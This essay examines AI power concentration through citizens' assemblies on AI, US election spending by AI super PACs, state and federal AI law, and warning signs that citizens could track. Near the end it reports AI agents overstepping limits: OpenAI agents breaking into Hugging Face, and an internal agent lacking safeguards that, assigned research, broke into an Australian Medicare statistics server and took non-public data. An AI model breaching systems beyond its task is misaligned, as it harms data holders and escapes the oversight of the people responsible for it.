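Adults can learn sooner, and employers could teach many of them, but the European Union now requires less of employers. According to Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), companies that provide or use AI originally had to take steps to ensure that relevant staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". Since July 2026 they have only had to "support the development" of it. Even the stricter rule was about people who operate AI systems for a company, and they can learn to do that safely without learning who controls the systems.

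Education may not be the most urgent need. For *AI and Democracy*, Shevin, Born and Kirby (2026) interviewed 40 people who work on the subject, including researchers, campaigners and funders. The three priorities they drew from the interviews were stronger public institutions, independent measurement of AI's effects, and a direct effort to address who owns and controls the technology. Civic education was not one of them. That makes sense if time is short, because well-informed citizens can achieve little when no institution has the power to act on their complaints.

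Adults also have more reason to learn when their opinion is likely to affect a decision. Ten hours of reading about AI would be worth much more to the nurse if she sat on a twelve-person hospital committee choosing an AI supplier, or in a citizens' assembly, where learning is part of the job.

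## What can citizens' assemblies add?

A citizens' assembly gives a small group, chosen by lot, the time and evidence to judge an issue that most voters have never studied. This format suits AI power concentration, which hardly anyone names as a priority. But none of the main deliberative exercises on AI so far has produced decisions that a government or company had to follow, and most gave participants little chance to discuss who controls the AI companies.

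### From the lottery to the vote

In November 2025 the AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held an assembly for French-speaking Switzerland with the University of Geneva. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Federal Statistical Office drew 7,000 addresses at random, and the organisers sent each one a questionnaire about AI. Of the 734 people who answered, 177 were willing to commit four days.

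Of the 177 volunteers, 49% had been to university, compared with 44% of everyone who answered, and a smaller share placed themselves on the political right. The organisers therefore used a weighted draw, which gives people from under-represented groups a better chance of selection. University graduates made up 37.5% of the final 40. Weighting can't correct for willingness to take part, because all 40 had offered to spend two weekends on AI, and only about 2.5% of the people who got the letter had done so.

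Participants questioned two members of parliament and several experts, then talked in small groups under rules they had agreed on, such as sharing speaking time fairly. They narrowed a long list of concerns to eight and then to five. On the last day they drafted 20 proposals, edited them together and settled disagreements by vote.

After many assemblies, the authority that called the assembly officially states which recommendations it accepts and why it rejects the others. The Swiss assembly could not expect such a reply because a university had called it.

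A deliberative poll, which James Fishkin of Stanford University developed, ends with a survey instead of a list of proposals. A random sample larger than a citizens' assembly answers questions, reads briefing material, discusses it in small groups, hears from experts and then answers the same questions again. A control group answers both surveys without deliberating, so researchers can separate the effect of the discussions from that of outside events.

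A deliberative poll's larger sample also makes its results more reliable. In a random group of 40, support for a proposal could easily be 15 percentage points higher or lower than in the whole population, compared with about five points in a group of 400. But participants in a deliberative poll can only judge options that someone else has written, whereas an assembly can draft its own.

### Denmark's consensus conferences

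Denmark pioneered the use of lay panels to advise a parliament on new technology. Its parliament set up a Board of Technology in the mid-1980s, and in 1987 the board held its first consensus conference, on genetic engineering in industry and farming. American health officials already used that name for meetings where medical experts agreed on the best treatments. The Danes replaced the experts with about 15 lay people, whom they found at first through newspaper advertisements and not by lot. (Cambridge, Massachusetts, had similarly picked its 1976 review board by hand.)

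The panel spent two weekends preparing and wrote its own questions. It then questioned experts in public for several days and wrote a report, in which the experts could correct only factual mistakes.

After the 1987 conference, parliament kept the genetic engineering of animals out of its first biotechnology research programme. After a 1989 conference on food irradiation, it rejected the process for everything except dried spices. Legislators may already have been leaning that way. Still, the conferences had advantages that most later exercises lacked. Parliament had created the board, and the panels often met while a decision was pending. The board also paid for hundreds of local debates on biotechnology, so the discussion reached people outside the panel.

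The board itself depended on political goodwill. By 2012 the state had withdrawn its regular funding, and the board had become an independent foundation.

### What companies have asked

Meta has run the largest series of deliberations on AI. In October 2023, it and Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, who met by video in groups of ten moderated by software. The questions included whether chatbots should use people's past conversations, seem human or serve as romantic partners, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*. Meta's own account, *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024), reports that views on some questions shifted by as much as 20.5%.

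Another forum, in October 2024, brought together about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. They judged 19 proposals about AI agents and mostly wanted to know what an agent was doing and to control what it remembered. In November 2025, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash joined Meta for a forum of 503 Americans and Indians. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that outside academics and non-profits checked the briefing material for balance. Participants were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks, but wanted safeguards, such as a right of final approval, before agents handled medical or financial ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make the strongest public models, did not take part.

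Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* credits the first forum with influencing its notices about how AI uses personal data and prompting a decision to make its AI agents more neutral by default. Only Meta can know whether it would have done these things anyway. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* names no product that changed because of the later forum.

Meta chooses the topics for its forums, and most have been about how its products behave. It came closest to asking about power in November 2025, when it asked 550 people in a forum on wearable devices who should decide the rules for that technology.

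In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Soon afterwards Alice Siu, who helps run the Stanford laboratory, criticised how companies make such rules. In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Siu (2025) wrote that small groups often decide how AI behaves "behind closed doors". Participants in Meta's first forum had discussed romantic chatbots two years earlier, but the forum did not let the public see the guidelines.

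Anthropic went further in one respect, by letting the public write rules for a model. In 2023 it worked with a non-profit called the Collective Intelligence Project to ask about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI system should follow. People voted on one another's suggestions online and could add their own, but did not discuss them face to face. Anthropic then trained a test model on the resulting principles. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, says in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that this model's answers were less biased in some areas than those of a model trained on the company's own principles. Landemore also advised a 2023 OpenAI programme that funded ten teams to test ways of consulting the public. She complains that it never grew to near the scale OpenAI could support.

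The experiment did not become Anthropic's usual practice. In January 2026, the company published a new constitution for its Claude models, written by a small internal team with advice from Claude and some outside experts. The document tells Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. The rule is valuable, but Anthropic can change it without asking the public.

### What governments have asked

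Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI from February to April 2024, while it chaired meetings of the EU's governments. *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (Petit and Oleart, 2026) describes the panel's three weekends from first-hand observation. The foreign ministry asked 60 citizens how AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brought, and what politicians and companies should focus on. The questions were based on the assumption that AI would keep developing, and the panel's scope did not include AI's growing centralisation. EU negotiators had agreed on the main AI law two months before the panel began.

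More than 40 experts took part, mostly from universities, consultancies and business. Trade unions and digital rights groups were missing. When participants were more critical of AI than the organisers had expected, the organisers changed the speaker line-up for the last weekend. In its nine messages, the panel favoured private investment, low taxes and partnerships between government and business. The ministry had asked for broad "visions" instead of specific recommendations, and promised only to pass them on to politicians.

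Petit and Oleart call this citizenwashing: officials used the panel to make existing policy look like the public's choice. They have good evidence that the organisers steered the discussion, but less evidence that the steering changed the outcome. The 60 Belgians might have wanted more investment in AI regardless of who spoke to them. The researchers could also follow only the French-speaking groups. A second panel that heard from unions and campaigners would have helped test whether the choice of speakers mattered.

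Snohomish County, north of Seattle, gave its residents a narrower task but more freedom to reject AI. In 2025 two local news organisations reported that officials in Washington State were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails and draft policy. After reading the stories, a county councillor sponsored a resolution supporting an assembly. In spring 2026, 29 residents spent three weekends working out how the county should use AI, or whether it should use it at all. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that they were surprised by how much AI the county already had, including licence plate cameras and a tool that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers.

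Each recommendation needed 80% support, and 35 passed. Members wanted humans to make all final decisions and staff to disclose when they used AI to answer emails. They also asked for a permanent oversight board of experts, residents and county employees, which could keep checking on the county after the assembly ended.

The non-profit that ran the assembly wanted to focus on what the county directly controlled, so facilitators kept steering members away from the environmental effects of data centres. Several members wrote proposals on that subject in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to print them as an appendix. The council promised only to consider the recommendations. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, a notice for an event in November, reports that the assembly approved the recommendations but mentions none that had become law.

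| Exercise | People | Who set the question | Was control of AI companies open for discussion? | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford and Meta, 2023 | 1,545 | Meta, with Stanford | No, only chatbot design | Meta says it influenced several design choices |
| Anthropic and Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 | The organisers, though people could add rules | No, only the model's behaviour | A test model |
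| Belgium, 2024 | 60 | Foreign ministry | Hardly | Nine messages to politicians |
| Stanford and six companies, 2025 | 503 | The companies, with Stanford | No, only the use and design of agents | Meta names no product change |
| Switzerland, 2025 | 40 | EPFL chose AI; members chose the issues | Yes | 20 proposals, with no duty to reply |
| Snohomish County, 2026 | 29 | The county and the non-profit | Only through the county's own use of AI | 35 recommendations for the council to consider |

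The Swiss members, who had the most freedom, came closest to addressing power. They asked for a federal AI office, an independent body to audit AI, and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses.

They also asked for long-term public funding of AI research and named EPFL as one possible recipient. Marcel Salathé, the head of the hosting centre, had given the introductory talk on AI and spoken again the next day. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and publicly funded research may well be a sensible counterweight to large companies. But when a host could benefit from the recommendations, someone else should give the introductory talk.

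### Why participants warmed to AI

Participants in both of Meta's chatbot forums and in the Swiss assembly became more favourable towards AI on average. In 2024, the share of Turkish participants who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84%, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*.

Some participants may have lost fears that had little basis, since the change in 2023 was greatest among people who had known little about AI. But the organisers all had an interest in AI's success, and they helped choose what participants learned. Although Meta's control groups can rule out the effect of news stories that everyone saw, they can't show whether different briefings would have moved people the other way. Testing that would mean giving two groups briefings written by different authors.

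People can come to like AI more without trusting its owners more. The Swiss assembly wanted a tax and independent audits even though its members had become more positive about AI. In Snohomish, a software engineer who used AI every day began to give more weight to its social effects, while a woman who had hoped to stop the county from using AI came to see its value for translation.

### Do governments adopt the recommendations?

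The overall record is better than the AI exercises suggest, though it is patchy. In 2020 the OECD reviewed almost 300 deliberative exercises on many subjects and found implementation data for only 55. In about three-quarters of those, authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations. Authorities that did little had less reason to keep records, so the share across all assemblies is probably lower.

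A government may not fully keep even a strong promise to a citizens' assembly, as happened in France. President Emmanuel Macron told the 150 members of a climate assembly that he would pass on their proposals "without filter", but his government then dropped or diluted many of them. In 2021, the members gave the government's response an average grade of 3.3 out of 10.

Assemblies have had more influence where a referendum followed. In Ireland, an assembly recommended legal abortion in 2017, and 66% of voters agreed the next year. In 2024, however, Irish voters rejected two amendments on family and care that were based on another assembly's recommendations, although the government had changed the wording.

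An Irish parliamentary committee has recommended a national citizens' assembly on AI, and had to repeat the request in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports that a patients' organisation had already convened a jury of 24 people, who called for strong laws on AI in health care.

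### What an assembly could do about AI power concentration

Rational ignorance is much less of a problem in an assembly than in an election because each vote counts for far more. Members of the Snohomish assembly each put in about 40 hours. Their recommendation to use AI to help employees, but not to replace whole departments, won 79% of the vote and missed the 80% threshold by a single vote, if all 29 members voted.

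Assembly members, who are chosen by lot, also have less to gain than politicians do from recommending a law to control AI companies, because it brings them no office or power. Their support could help an honest politician propose such a law without arousing as much suspicion.

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a forum post, argues that citizens' assemblies are good at setting values and at judging afterwards whether institutions respected them, but too slow and inexpert to diagnose a technical failure. It suggests that an assembly set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency. One question of this kind is whom a military robot should obey when a court and a president disagree. People can debate that without knowing how to build the robot.

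The objection that a few dozen people can't represent a country is partly right. An assembly that small is a poor substitute for a poll, and a high threshold such as Snohomish's protects only against chance majorities within the assembly. The philosopher Cristina Lafont has a deeper objection, which Petit and Oleart quote: "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many." Citizens outside the assembly have no more reason to defer to a member chosen by lottery than to an expert, and most will not have changed their minds.

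Since 2010, panels of about two dozen Oregon citizens have studied selected ballot measures, and the state has printed their one-page findings in the pamphlet it sends to voters. In a 2010 experiment, people who read the findings on a sentencing measure were much less likely to support it. The measure still passed, although the panel had opposed it by 21 votes to 3, so voters did not defer to the panel. Towns that vote on data centres could use the same method to explain what a permit might require of the owner.

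Landemore wants consultation on a much larger scale. She proposes that AI companies first ask hundreds of millions of their users what they want from AI, followed by online deliberation and a global citizens' assembly. She admits that the companies' models would summarise the answers, and that these models' outputs can reflect more extreme values than those of ordinary people. This is a serious flaw in a consultation about AI power concentration, because the companies would control the record of what people thought about the companies' power. In September 2026 she and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, called for an assembly independent of both companies and governments, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. Rivals might find such a body easier to trust, but it would still need inspectors to tell it what the companies were doing.

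The German-speaking region of Belgium addresses sponsor control more directly by giving citizens a say over the agenda. Since 2019, a standing council of 24 people, chosen by lot, has picked the subjects for the region's assemblies. The regional parliament has to debate the assemblies' recommendations and give reasons if it rejects any. A council like this could choose the power of AI companies as a subject even if every party preferred the kind of silence Crenson described in Gary.

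However, parliament can still reject an assembly's recommendations, and the assembly has nothing to withhold in response. It relies on voters, workers or courts to impose consequences if it is ignored. A law that required a public reply, or sent some recommendations straight to a referendum, would help, but citizens would have to get that law passed while governments still needed their votes.

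## Does public pressure change AI policy?

A citizens' assembly can only recommend, so politicians can safely ignore it unless enough voters care about the result. In 2025 and 2026, public and organised opposition helped keep AI companies from getting some of what they wanted from American governments. There is much less evidence that that opposition produced new limits on the companies, and hardly any of the new rules deal with concentrated power.

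### Whose wishes predict policy

The best-known evidence that ordinary Americans have little influence over their government comes from *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They used surveys about 1,779 proposed changes to national policy between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, they estimated support among people on middle incomes and among the affluent, defined as people at the 90th income percentile. They also recorded the positions of 43 prominent interest groups and checked whether the change happened within four years.

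On its own, support from middle-income Americans predicted US policy fairly well. But once Gilens and Page accounted for what affluent people and interest groups wanted, its effect fell almost to zero. The government adopted about 18% of the changes that a fifth of affluent people favoured, and about 45% of those that four-fifths favoured. Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, the government made it only 43% of the time.

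Critics replied that the two income groups usually want the same things. *When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, examined how often each group got its way. Reason's *No, the U.S. Is Not an Oligarchy* reports that majorities of the two groups agreed nine times out of ten. They disagreed on only 185 policies, and the affluent got their way on 53% of those, which is too close to half to rule out chance.

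Gilens and Page accepted that ordinary people often get what they want, but thought this happened only because richer people wanted it too. That would be little comfort if the owners of AI companies gained from something that took away everyone else's influence. But the study provides little evidence about such owners, because it used people at the 90th income percentile to represent the rich. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, points out that a family at that percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, roughly what two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn together.

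Enns also challenges the statistics. The preferences of middle-income and affluent people correlate at 0.94, so it is very hard to tell which group politicians followed. In earlier work, Gilens tried to solve this by studying only policies where support differed by more than ten percentage points between income groups. The invented figures below show how that can mislead. Each row represents the same number of proposals.

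| Who likes the proposals more | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Share that became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rich | 30% | 50% | 35% |
| The rich | 50% | 70% | 45% |
| The poor | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| The poor | 70% | 50% | 35% |

An average of 35% of proposals become law whether 30%, 50% or 70% of the poor support them. When support among the rich rises from 30% to 50% to 70%, the share that become law rises from 25% to 35% to 45%. This could mean that politicians respond only to the rich. Politicians who weighed both groups equally would also produce exactly these figures if proposals that the rich preferred had a ten-point head start for some other reason, such as costing the government less.

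Enns found the same problem in simulations based on Gilens's data. When he gave rich and poor equal influence, Gilens's method still showed the poor having none. When he gave the rich all the influence, a corrected method wrongly showed both groups having some. He concludes that we can't tell from the data whether the government ignores people on low or middle incomes. When he treated the public as a single group, its opinions predicted policy at least as well as the positions of business groups did. He worries that people who believe they have no influence will stop taking part in politics.

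These surveys also leave out some of the decisions where companies may have the most influence. Pollsters can only ask about proposals they have heard of, and they seldom ask about technical rules that officials and companies settle between themselves.

### When business wins quietly

Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist at Oxford, calls decisions of this kind "quiet politics". In *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2012), he argues that "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

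When few voters are watching, politicians tend to defer to experts, many of whom work for the companies affected. Governments often leave the details to committees that include those companies, and journalists rely on the same experts. Once voters pay attention, a politician who sides with a company risks losing votes, and the company's expertise counts for less.

Companies can still win a public fight, especially if they stay united. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) compares two Swiss referendums. Voters approved limits on executive pay despite business opposition, but rejected an inheritance tax after business associations presented it as a threat to small family firms. In the United States, Mark Smith studied well over 2,000 issues on which the Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, took a position. According to American Affairs, he found that the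 chamber tended to lose unless the public agreed with it.

Culpepper's argument implies that companies will mostly get their way on the details of AI law, since voters ranked AI last of 13 issues in September 2026. It also implies that companies will prefer campaigns that don't mention AI, and will do worse when a proposal becomes a visible local fight, as with data centres, or when they disagree among themselves. By the same reasoning, measures against AI power concentration will make the least progress, because few voters ask for them and the largest companies have the most to lose.

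### AI money in the 2026 elections

Factions of the AI industry have funded rival super PACs, which can spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, among others. It supports one national set of AI rules instead of separate state laws.

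Public First supports stricter regulation, and its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic gave $20 million to a related non-profit, Public First Action. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the non-profit wants states to keep their authority over AI, whistleblowers to have legal protection, and lawmakers to get advance notice of what companies making advanced AI are doing.

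Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April, according to *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026). Axios reported in July that groups campaigning for AI safety were far behind. One of these groups, Guardrails Alliance, whose backers included tech workers, had raised $5 million by June, according to *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC* (Wimbish, 2026). Meta's own super PACs planned to spend $65 million (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026).

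As Culpepper's argument predicts, the advertisements said little about AI. Fortune (2026) found that AI and cryptocurrency groups in the Illinois primaries only occasionally alluded to their industries and mostly promised to oppose President Trump and support liberal policies. They could have been trying to keep public attention away from AI regulation, but any sensible campaign would do the same if voters cared more about Trump than about AI.

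By summer, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, and only one had lost (CNBC). A group can raise its success rate by backing candidates who would win anyway, so this record is less impressive than it sounds. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this effect in the results of the largest cryptocurrency group, whose strategy the AI groups copied. All 74 of the favourites that group backed won, but only ten of its 18 candidates in competitive races did.

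The AI groups became more cautious as the general election approached. In late October, Sledge calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that the two main networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, and that only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. The groups may also have wanted to gain grateful allies in Congress, which cost less to do in safe seats.

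The AI groups spent heavily on only a few candidates, and most of them lost. Most of the Republicans the groups backed lost, as did their most expensive general-election candidate, in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", but it had an obvious interest in saying so. If voters were turning against Republicans in general, these candidates could have lost regardless of AI. To show that AI money hurt them, a researcher would need to compare them with similar Republicans who hadn't received any.

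### Alex Bores's campaign

The two networks spent $21.3 million on one Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Leading the Future set out to defeat one of the candidates, Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for the most advanced AI. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June 2026.

Bores's defeat is weak evidence that the industry punished a politician for regulating it. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that super PACs in favour of AI safety spent $19 million supporting Bores, more than twice the $8 million that Leading the Future spent against him. Lasher was already the favourite, and Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor, gave $10 million to support him. On election night Lasher told the two AI companies, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you", and pledged to pursue the same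 AI regulations as Bores.

Leading the Future may still have influenced other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to them. A state legislator who is considering an AI bill now knows that someone might spend $8 million against her. If she decides not to introduce it, nobody will record the decision, just as nobody recorded most of the times people kept quiet about Gary's smoke.

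Bores thinks the attacks backfired. He said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Blue Rose Research found that AI had risen in importance to voters more than any other issue it measured but still ranked 29th out of 39.

In September Bores started a non-profit called Who Decides, which aims to make the public's say over AI an issue in the 2028 election. *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the group had raised $10 million and hoped to raise another $20 million in 2027. It plans to work through existing organisations in 11 closely contested states and help them agree on a minimum set of demands. Bores had used a similar approach for the RAISE Act, which 55 organisations supported.

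Only Democratic politicians had contacted Who Decides by its launch, although Bores said he was open to anyone. That could become a weakness, because much of the suspicion of AI companies comes from Republican voters, who might lose interest if AI regulation became a Democratic cause.

### The fight over state laws

The strongest evidence that opposition can defeat the AI industry comes from the industry's attempts to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill of about a thousand pages that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she had voted for the bill without knowing the ban was in it.

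Then opponents drew attention to the ban. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, as did 17 Republican governors, children's safety groups and musicians who feared AI copies of their voices. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Supporters tried again later that year through the annual defence bill, but failed. NOTUS attributes both defeats to bipartisan opposition.

The ban advanced while hardly anyone knew about it and collapsed once more people did, as Culpepper would expect, but most voters probably never heard of it. The governors and attorneys general who opposed it were defending their own powers, and the other groups against it had members and lobbyists. The industry was also split, since Amodei had publicly opposed the ban. Organised opposition clearly mattered, but there is much less evidence that the general public did.

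In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit may discourage states from passing AI laws. Leading the Future was still calling for a national framework in August 2026.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in the same month as Trump's order. Before signing it, she negotiated changes that brought it closer to a milder California law that some AI companies already accepted. Public support and a broad coalition helped pass the law, but most New Yorkers could not follow the negotiations over what it would require.

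### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. As Görgen observed, no public authority can demand reports or punish a company that breaks its promises.

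The public wanted an accord like this, and Trump's party faced an election five weeks after the signing. But opinion had been much the same for months, so a change in opinion can't easily explain why the accord came in September.

By then, OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face, in July, and some company leaders had begun calling for a slowdown. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September. Bores told Gioino that 16 members of Congress contacted him in the following week, and that the basics of the issue had stayed the same but its urgency had "changed a lot". Politicians appear to have reacted much faster to events among insiders than to polls.

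The accord's contents also suit the industry. It requires no government approval, and companies can leave it without breaking any law. In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate to regulate AI. Two years later, when public concern had hardly changed, he said that requiring government approval would be "disastrous".

On this evidence, security incidents best explain when Trump acted, and industry preferences best explain the terms. Public opinion may have made it easier for him to act, but nothing yet shows that he would have done less without it. White House records could change this assessment if they showed that officials cited the election or that companies gave up something they wanted to keep.

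### The superintelligence bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act the same month. Their bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain traits that might lead to it, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the bill's definitions would make some existing AI illegal. Casar now says a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, should be a priority for the next Congress.

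Industry preference probably does not explain the bill, which would close down much of the industry's research. The summer's break-ins did not create Sanders's opposition either, since he had already called for a national pause on new data centres in December 2025. The idea behind the bill also has public support. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or at all, though the institute campaigns for such limits.

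Still, two politicians can introduce a bill because they believe in it, regardless of public opinion. A better test of public pressure would be whether legislators who had opposed a ban began to support one after hearing from voters. So far, opposing the bill has done legislators little visible political harm, which is unsurprising when so few people choose a candidate because of AI.

### A comparison with Europe

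European governments have sometimes turned public anger into stronger laws than the United States has. In *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, Grossmann (2026) interviewed Culpepper and Taeku Lee about their book *Billionaire Backlash*. Culpepper and Lee surveyed nearly 70,000 people in six countries and found that reading real news stories about corporate scandals fairly consistently increased support for regulation. Many other factors also affected whether a law passed.

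When Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance in June 2013, the European Parliament was already considering a privacy bill. By Culpepper's account, Google had more lobbyists working on the bill than the European Commission had officials, and amendments were filling it with loopholes. Snowden's documents angered voters while politicians had a bill to vote on. The loopholes were closed, and the bill became the General Data Protection Regulation, which other countries have since copied.

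The Obama administration was still discussing what a privacy law might contain. It also had a conflict of interest, because its National Security Agency had done the spying. Officials consulted the technology companies closely. By the time a bill reached Congress, neither the companies nor privacy campaigners liked it, and it failed.

Culpepper and Lee chose their cases to learn how reform can succeed, and Lee admits that the average effect of all scandals may be small. But the contrast suggests that campaigners should have a bill ready before they need it. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, the EU passed the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms can use their position against competitors. But Europe's advantage doesn't always last. The EU relaxed its AI literacy rule for employers in July 2026, and probably few voters noticed.

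A scandal can also divide the public. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, left-leaning American media emphasised weak regulation and right-leaning media emphasised the founder's dishonesty. Their audiences drew different conclusions, and the scandal did not produce the reforms that campaigners wanted. The power of AI companies may be a more promising subject for campaigners, since voters in both parties already distrust the companies' motives.

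### Safety or power?

A rule can make AI safer without changing who controls it. The table separates these two aims and gives the best-supported explanation for each measure.

| Measure | Most likely explanation | Effect on concentrated power |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat of the ban on state AI laws, 2025 | State officials and organised groups; a divided industry | Indirect: states can still act |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | A broad coalition, then private bargaining | Little: mainly safety |
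| White House accord, 2026 | Security incidents and industry consent | None: safety only |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (not law) | Its sponsors' views, with some public support | Partial: would block the most powerful systems, but not change who owns existing ones |
| Court order against Google, 2025 | An antitrust case begun in 2020 | Direct: competition |
| EU Digital Markets Act, 2022 | Determined regulators, after a scandal | Direct: competition |

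The court order against Google is the clearest American example of a limit on a company's power. In September 2025 a federal judge ordered Google to share some search data with competitors and banned exclusive deals for distributing its search engine and its Gemini AI app. He refused to make the company sell its Chrome browser. The government had sued five years earlier, before chatbots became popular, so public pressure over AI can't have prompted the lawsuit.

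None of the measures in the table directly limits how a government may use AI, although most of the risk in nonplus's estimates involves a head of government. A president is unlikely to propose such limits in an accord he negotiates himself. Congress could impose them when it approves military and police budgets.

Any such limit would also have to survive after people stopped paying attention. Congress tightened bank regulation in 2010, after the financial crisis, and loosened it for some banks eight years later. Alastair Mactaggart, a Californian property developer, found a partial solution. He gathered signatures for a public vote on privacy, and in 2018 the state legislature passed its own law instead, partly because it could amend that law later. Companies immediately began trying to weaken it, so in 2020 Mactaggart put a second law to the voters, which legislators could strengthen but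 not weaken. About 56% approved it.

Voters in other states with similar referendums could protect a limit on AI in the same way. But a federal law blocking state AI laws could override that limit, however large the majority that voted for it.

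## What would citizens need to be able to see?

Voters can only ask for limits on things they know about, and much of AI power concentration, unlike the smoke in Gary, could happen out of sight. A company might use its best model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. A ministry might sign a secret contract that determines whose orders a police system follows.

The facts citizens would need exist, mostly in the records of companies, ministries and tax offices. Several US states and the European Union now make AI companies disclose some of these facts, but the laws deal far more with accidents and weapons than with the concentration of power.

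### Five warning signs

| Warning sign | What outsiders could follow | Who holds the data | What the public sees now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal models pull further ahead of public ones | Months between first internal use and release; both models' scores on the same tests | AI companies | What the companies choose to announce |
| A few owners hold most computing power | Each owner's share of AI chips, and how much of it goes to the owner's own research | Chip makers, cloud companies, AI companies | Outside estimates of ownership; little about use |
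| Fewer people direct the strongest systems | How many people can use them without the normal safeguards, and who can switch those off | AI companies, government agencies | Almost nothing |
| AI enters military and police command | Which orders AI gives or carries out, how many suppliers there are, and whom the systems obey in a dispute | Defence ministries, police forces, contractors | Budgets, general policies, some contracts |
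| Public revenue comes to depend on AI companies | The share of all tax that they pay | Tax authorities | Company accounts; rarely an official total |

Most people judge AI by the models they can use. If a company's internal model is a year ahead, legislators may be debating rules for a system that its maker has already surpassed. Forethought recommends that developers share information about what their models can do, how they are meant to behave and how the company uses its computing power. The use of computing power matters because a company that moves half its chips from serving customers to automated research may soon be far ahead of its competitors.

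None of these signs proves that anyone is gaining too much power. A six-month gap before release may mean the company is testing carefully, and a short list of people with access helps prevent theft. It would be more worrying if the gap grew while the list shrank, and the people left on it answered to one executive or head of government.

Regular figures on the share of government revenue that comes from AI companies would give citizens time to react. In an invented example, AI companies pay 2% of a government's revenue, and their payments grow by 50% a year while other revenue grows by 4%. Their share would pass 5% in the third year and 25% in the eighth. Citizens who became concerned at 5% would have about five years before their government relied on a few companies for a quarter of its money. Australia already publishes the income and tax of each large company every year, so researchers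 there could calculate much of this share.

### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. It then got the Medicare server to carry out its instructions and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

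The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Australians could not have judged the danger from the products they used, and they did not hear about the breach for 97 days.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI records the breach | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 |
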